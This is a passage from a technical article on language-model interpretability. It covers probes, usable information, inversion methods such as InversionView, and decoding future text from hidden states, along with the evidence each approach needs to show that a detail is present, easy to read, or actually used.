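
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. In the example, the usable information about the allergy is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for a family that includes every function. A later layer could compute whether the two stored numbers differ and pass on the result, which would raise the first figure to 1 bit. Computation can thus create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted version contains the whole message,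 but a reader without the key can't do anything with it.

The third step of the argument requires V to describe what the rest of this particular model does. A successful search reveals little about what the later layers do, because the search runs the original model thousands of times, which those layers can't do.

### When a failed probe does mean missing information

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information is missing". The Turkish result is the same kind of failure. Their conclusion holds for the unrounded hidden state at the last position, as long as the prompt determines the answer, but it is too broad for many things that researchers probe.

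Because of the causal mask, a probe on the state at "Thanks" can't detect whether the prompt later mentions a fish. A probe will also fail, as it should, on a question the prompt leaves open, such as whether the patient recovered.

Rounding can also destroy information, because no probe can distinguish two texts once they have the same rounded state. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the model's weights and found no such collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports a test that instead rounded the hidden states, in Llama 3 and Qwen models. Rounding to 8 bits per number caused no collisions in a sample of up to 100,000 texts, but rounding to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in the deepest layers.

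Even where the claim holds, a failed probe can be informative. An attention layer computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying the normalized state by matrices, so it starts with a linear readout, as a linear probe does. If a good linear probe can't recover a fact, an attention head in the next layer probably can't select it directly either, though a feedforward network might first convert it into a linearly readable form.

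### Present, readable and used

The argument from invertibility runs together three claims about a detail in a text, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The state contains the detail | Find the texts that match the state to within the noise, and check that they all share the detail |
| The detail is easy to read | Train a simple decoder and test it on new texts, against one that has only a baseline such as the word's identity |
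| The model uses the detail | Change the detail in the state, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes accordingly |

Researchers have long disagreed about probes, partly over whether they should test that a detail is present or that it is easy to read. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on a control task in which each word has a random label, since only memorization helps there. Pimentel and colleagues object that researchers should always use the most accurate probe, because a weaker one underestimates the information. Their advice works for testing whether a detail is present, but a restricted probe is better for testing whether it is easy to read.

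Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target property, and later layers may never use the property. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech. In an example from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose among about 50 candidates. When it chose wrongly, a linear probe on the final layer still found the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate for guessing.

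*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found that the vectors that reveal the count to a probe are not always the ones that affect the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count.

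*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates information that can be decoded from information the model uses, within a single probe that detects whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break each state into a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer reversed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of directions that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random directions reversed 1%.

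Changing the state is the right kind of test for use, as in the experiment that edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation and steered the rhyme. But it can also mislead if the method for changing the state is too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested whether models follow a simple algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. The test has four steps:

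1. Transform the hidden states of two prompts with an invertible map.
2. Swap the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Transform the result back into a hidden state.
4. Check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

With a complex enough map, the test succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Injectivity helps explain this, because a state that identifies the prompt lets the map compute the variable itself and then build a state that produces the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map that passes the test exists for any network and any algorithm. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model. An intervention is therefore better evidence if the change is simple and the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

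### InversionView: reading what many inputs share

Exact inversion finds the one text that fits a vector. Xinting Huang and colleagues designed *InversionView* to find all the inputs that nearly fit and to see what they have in common. For a vector z, a function f that gives the vector for each input x, and a distance D, they define the set

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

The vector contains "penicillin" if every input in the set mentions it, but not if the inputs mention many different drugs, at least at the resolution set by ε.

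There are usually far too many inputs to list, so they train a small decoder to write inputs that fit a given vector. The decoder tends to return the most likely inputs, so they add noise to the vector and make the choice of tokens more random. They then run every sample through the original model and measure how far its vector is from the given one, which shows whether the sample belongs in the set. The decoder might still miss some inputs that belong. Three-digit addition has few enough problems to check them all, and in the cases they examined, the decoder gave every problem in the set a reasonable chance of appearing.

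The addition model has two layers and gets 98% of problems right. The next table shows the output of one attention head at the equals sign for the problem 550 + 737. Distance is the length of the difference between two vectors, divided by the length of the original vector.

| Other problem | Hundreds digits | Distance from 550 + 737 |
|---|---|---|
| 539 + 709 | 5 and 7 | 0.000 |
| 710 + 571 | 7 and 5 | 0.009 |
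| 570 + 691 | 5 and 6 | 0.073 |
| 805 + 507 | 8 and 5 | 0.102 |
| 676 + 185 | 6 and 1 | 0.509 |

With a threshold of 0.005, the head's output means that the first number begins with 5 and the second with 7. At 0.05, it means that the hundreds digits are 5 and 7 in either order, and at 0.15 only that one of them is 5. Huang and colleagues usually set the threshold to 0.1 for this model, which would also admit 570 + 691. They argue that the readings differ in detail but don't contradict each other, since all come from the same distances. That is true, but the hundreds digits can be added from "5 and 7" and not from "one of them is 5", so the threshold affects what the head appears to do.

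The set of near matches shows that this head ignores the other four digits. A search that used all the hidden states would return only "550 + 737", which would not reveal this.

The method also showed that, although the model usually represents the two tens digits separately, some vectors encode only their sum when it is 9, so 7 and 2 look the same as 5 and 4. Nobody had thought to probe for this. A sum of 9 is the only case in which a carry from the ones digits also changes the hundreds digit. Huang and colleagues traced all the model's errors to such carries, which don't reliably reach the first digit of the answer.

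A threshold that is too small can make irrelevant details look important. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, the nearest matches after the first layer all begin with 98, so the state holds the first two digits. But no two problems give states more than 0.0184 apart at that position. When the researchers replaced the state with its average over all test problems, the model's predictions hardly changed, so the model did not use the digits in that state.

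In a second task, a model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. After attention in the first layer, the state at the letter identifies the letter, but counts of 3 and 4 are still close together until the feedforward network moves them apart. In the next layer, an attention head passes the count to the position where the model answers and drops most of the information about which letter was counted. Replacing the first head's output with its output for a string with a different count accounted for the whole change in the answer, which confirms that the model uses this route.

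The method treats all directions in the space as equally important, although a small change in one direction may affect the model much more than a large change in another. The largest model Huang and colleagues studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined only a few important attention heads in it.

### What the states hold about text to come

A model that has read "Madison Square Garden is located in" will probably continue with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of such a continuation they could read from the single hidden state at "in". They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and predicted tokens beyond the next one, such as "York".

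The researchers' most successful method inserts the state at the end of an unrelated prompt in the same model. The prompt is ten vectors they trained to bring out the continuation. At the best layers, the result matched the model's own later tokens more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline using only word-pair frequencies. A linear map from the state to the later prediction did clearly worse than the trained prompt. When GPT-J was at least 90% confident in its next-token prediction, the trained prompt recovered the token after it 95% of the time.

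Two details make these figures look better than they would for ordinary text. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They also gave the model the correct tokens in between, so it predicts "York" with "New" already in front of it. The word-pair baseline shows that this help can't explain the whole result, but the linear map doesn't get it, so the comparison between the two methods doesn't measure only how readable the state is.

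In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of decoding the whole next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at a paragraph break. The first method inserts the states into a nearly blank prompt and has the model generate text. The second uses a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR embedding, which SONAR's decoder turns into text. For comparison, they gave the model the real paragraph's first few tokens or the whole preceding text.

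| What the writer received | Similarity to the model's own paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states in a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First 5 tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states mapped to a SONAR embedding | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The states at the break therefore provide about as much information as the first five tokens. The SONAR method recovered at least a related subject in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for the blank prompt, but the blank prompt reproduced moderately detailed facts more often (15% compared with 3%).

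The information also appears late. In Gemma-2-9B, texts decoded from states just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the next paragraph's topic, compared with 0.48 for texts decoded at the break itself. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively myopic and leave open how much it relies on the signals they decoded.

These results do not show that the states contain more than the input. The preceding text predicted the next paragraph much better than the states did, and in some of the experiments the prompt named the next topic. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore argues that claims about future content need a reconstruction baseline. One such baseline would recover as much of the input as possible from the same state, let the model continue that text, and compare the result with the direct readout. If the direct readout is better, the state holds the continuation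 in a more usable form than a record of the input would.

Input reconstruction can't detect this difference on its own, because a perfect inverter gives the same output at every layer, however much the model has computed by then. For the Madison Square Garden prompt, the correct output is the same six words at layer 0, where the model has not yet combined them, and at layer 14, where "New York" may already be easy to read. Running the recovered text through the model would produce "New York City" in both cases, because the model would compute it again.

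### Why the best layer depends on the measure

Different studies point to different layers as the most informative:

| Measure | Model | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between prompts' last states | Several | Grows |
| The same kind of distance, relative to the states' average length | Llama 3 and Qwen | Roughly constant |
| Time for exact search, token by token | GPT-2 Small | Rises slightly |
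| Exact recovery by optimizing all positions together | Llama-2-7B | Falls steeply |
| Words that Rep2Text recovers from one state | Llama-3.1-8B | Peaks a third to halfway up |
| Later tokens (*Future Lens*) | GPT-J | Peaks halfway up |
| Influence on the next paragraph's topic (*ParaScopes*) | A 42-layer model | Strongest 60% to 80% of the way up |
| Exact copies by the autoencoder LLMAE | Gemma-3-270M and Qwen2.5-0.5B | Peaks about two-thirds of the way up |

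Distances between states grow mainly because the states get longer, and the next layer's normalization removes most of this extra length. Absolute distance matters when noise of a fixed size disturbs the states, but relative distance is more useful for comparing how layers arrange texts.

How easily a search recovers the text depends on the search method. Testing a candidate at a deeper layer takes longer because the program has to run more of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the total time rises so little with depth because deep layers need fewer attempts. For the method that optimizes all positions together, unstable gradients are the more likely obstacle.

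When a method uses the model's own layers to write text, its results depend on how many layers remain. LLMAE's best depth may simply be the one that divides the layers well between encoding and decoding. The peak in *Future Lens* may reflect a similar trade-off, because few layers have processed an early state and few remain to turn a late one into words.

The ranking of layers can change with the baseline, even for one property in one model. Researchers often compare a probe on a layer's states with a probe on fixed word embeddings. A deep layer may do poorly in that comparison because the word has become harder to read from its states, even though the layer has added useful context. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures only what a layer adds to the word embedding. By this measure, part of speech remains accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies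 had found.
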